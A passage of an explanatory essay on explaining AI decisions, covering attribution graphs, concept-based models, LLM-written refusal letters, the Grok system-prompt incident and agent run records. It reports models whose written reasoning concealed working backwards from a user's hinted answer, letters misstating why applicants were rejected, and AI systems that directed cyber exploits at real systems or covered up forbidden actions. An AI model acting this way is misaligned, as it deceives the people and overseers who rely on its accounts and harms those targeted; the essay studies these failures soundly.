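where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph is thus a network of feature attributions that includes the steps between input and output. Since a short prompt can produce millions of connections, the researchers keep only the most influential. This typically removes nine-tenths of the units and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

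*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas units with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". These experiments provide better evidence than most attributions have, because their results could have contradicted the graph.

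The method can also expose false written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required a cosine it could not calculate, and told it the answer a user had got. The written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's steps led to that one instead. The researchers acknowledge that they knew what to look for. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds on the idea by tracing selected tokens of a model's reasoning.

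The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For a smaller test model, the uncorrected substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

Holding the attention pattern fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a unit marking the correct answer was active at B. It left out the more important step of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

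The substitute may also reach the right output through different steps than the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this on a tiny hand-built network that calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The substitute gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs, but in a single step, like a lookup table. Its training rewards accuracy and few active units, and a shortcut can satisfy both. The evidence that this happens in real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true steps.

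By late 2026, the teams that had pursued this research most ambitiously had changed direction. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models fully by breaking them into components and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates a model's internal state into ordinary sentences. It trains one copy of the model to describe the state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes get details wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in the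 text.

The method helped researchers when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The local explanation gave them a clue, but no explanation of that one reply could have contained the fault itself, because it was in the training data.

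### Building the explanation into the model

Madsen and colleagues criticize all these methods because nobody trained the model to make the explanations valid. They require an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention on the model, and the intervention to be of a kind the model encountered in training. Post hoc methods may meet both conditions in a particular case, but nothing guarantees it. This is fair, although an attribution graph whose predictions hold in an experiment on the original model has met the first condition for that experiment.

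Their alternative, Steerling-8B, is a language model with eight billion parameters. During training, a special mask token hides parts of the text, so the model learns to handle missing words, and masking a word later to measure its influence is a familiar input. Just before the output, the model also expresses its internal state as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts:

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

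Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c to the score of token y, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't account for. These terms add up exactly to the score, much like 3a and b² in the loan formula. A user can reduce a concept's contribution and see how the text changes. The model can also retrieve training documents that resemble an output, but the resemblance does not show that those documents caused the output.

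Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The concept layer takes up 4% of its parameters. In tests over a thousandfold range of computing power, the added structure reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow as computing power increased. The developers had to assemble more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

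These results weaken the assumption that a capable language model has to be opaque, at least for models of this size, which are far smaller than the leading ones. But the readable sum covers only the last step. It can show that a concept such as "financial risk" made the word "cannot" more likely, while the layers that activated the concept remain as hard to read as before. A label can also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues therefore claim only that the model can answer certain questions reliably, not that people can understand all of it.

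### When a language model writes the refusal letter

Lenders can also have a conventional model make the prediction and use a language model only to explain it. Few applicants can read SHAP values, so some developers have a language model turn them into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) examined whether letters written this way are equally good for everyone. They trained models on four datasets about loans, jobs and education, leaving out protected attributes such as sex and race. For each dataset, five language models then wrote letters to 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction, using each person's details and top three SHAP values.

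The better models rarely misreported whether a feature had counted for or against someone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time, while GPT-4o mini was right 71.2% of the time. Most errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, in which the letter usually presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad result. For example, some students with no failed classes read that their record showed past "challenges".

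Such errors can affect groups unequally even if the language model ignores group membership. In the data on employees, having one to five years of experience was always favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had that much experience. As a result, only 37% of women received letters that gave the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men.

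Other differences came from the protected attribute itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the race of rejected law school applicants, it assured 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their share to 10%. Because the letters were limited to 250 words, the assurance may have left less room for other information. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when the model could see race, compared with 28.0% when the researchers withheld it.

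Withholding protected attributes mostly removed this second kind of difference. It did not remove the errors about experience, but more accurate models did not make those errors. Only the two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the attributes were withheld. The study used one prompt design and did not survey applicants about how they understood the letters. Newer models may make fewer errors.

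The study measures accuracy by agreement with SHAP, which is not always what an applicant needs. The loan applicant's missed payment has a negative SHAP value when past applicants are the baseline, so a letter saying that the missed payment had counted against her would be a plausible falsehood by the study's standard, even though she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment.

### The product around the model

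The language model is one part of a chatbot or assistant. The company that runs the product usually adds a system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't see. Retrieval software may add documents to the model's input, and a memory feature may add notes from earlier conversations. The model may also call tools, such as a web search or a credit-scoring program, whose results become part of its input. A filter may then block or replace the model's answer.

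In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that on 14 May someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the version that answers posts on X. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

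By this account, the model's weights had not changed, so no one could have found the cause in its training or internal units. An attribution over the whole prompt could have highlighted the inserted instruction, and deleting the instruction would have confirmed its effect. But a user who saw only a question and a strange reply could not have run either test. Even the full prompt would not have shown who changed it or why the review had failed, and xAI's statement did not name whoever made the change.

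### The record of an agent's run

An agent is a language model that pursues a task through a series of actions, with software that carries them out. A record of the whole run can include the system prompt, every document and tool result, and every action in order. Suppose a lender's agent handles the loan application:

| Step | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt tells the agent to apply the current lending policy |
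| 2 | The agent requests the applicant's score, and the scoring tool returns 12 |
| 3 | The agent searches for the policy, and the search returns last year's version, with a cut-off of 10 |
| 4 | The agent refuses the loan |
| 5 | The agent writes a letter that gives the applicant's debt as the reason |

If the current cut-off is 13, she should have got the loan. The record shows the mistake at step 3, but neither the letter nor the SHAP values for her score would show it. An attribution for the refusal might correctly point to the number 10 in the policy, but not show that the document was out of date.

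The record shows what happened in one run. To find out whether the old policy made the difference, someone has to restart the agent from step 3 with the new policy. Because the model's outputs vary, one rerun is not enough. Even if the agent approves the loan in all 20 reruns, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 14%, at a 95% confidence level. Rare behaviour is much harder to study. If an agent takes an action once in 1,000 runs, someone would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Reruns also require the same conditions, which may be impossible to recreate if a website has changed or an email has already prompted a reply.

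The record also omits what happens between its entries. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances influenced it. The record may contain the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning can omit an influence, as the answers to the hinted questions did. Attribution graphs could help at a few critical tokens, but each graph covers only one token and many are uninformative.

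What an investigator can learn also depends on who writes the record and what it includes. The surrounding software should write it, because an agent's own summary of a run has the same weakness as its written reasoning. If the software had saved only the cut-off from step 3, without the document's date, the record would not have shown that the agent used the wrong policy.
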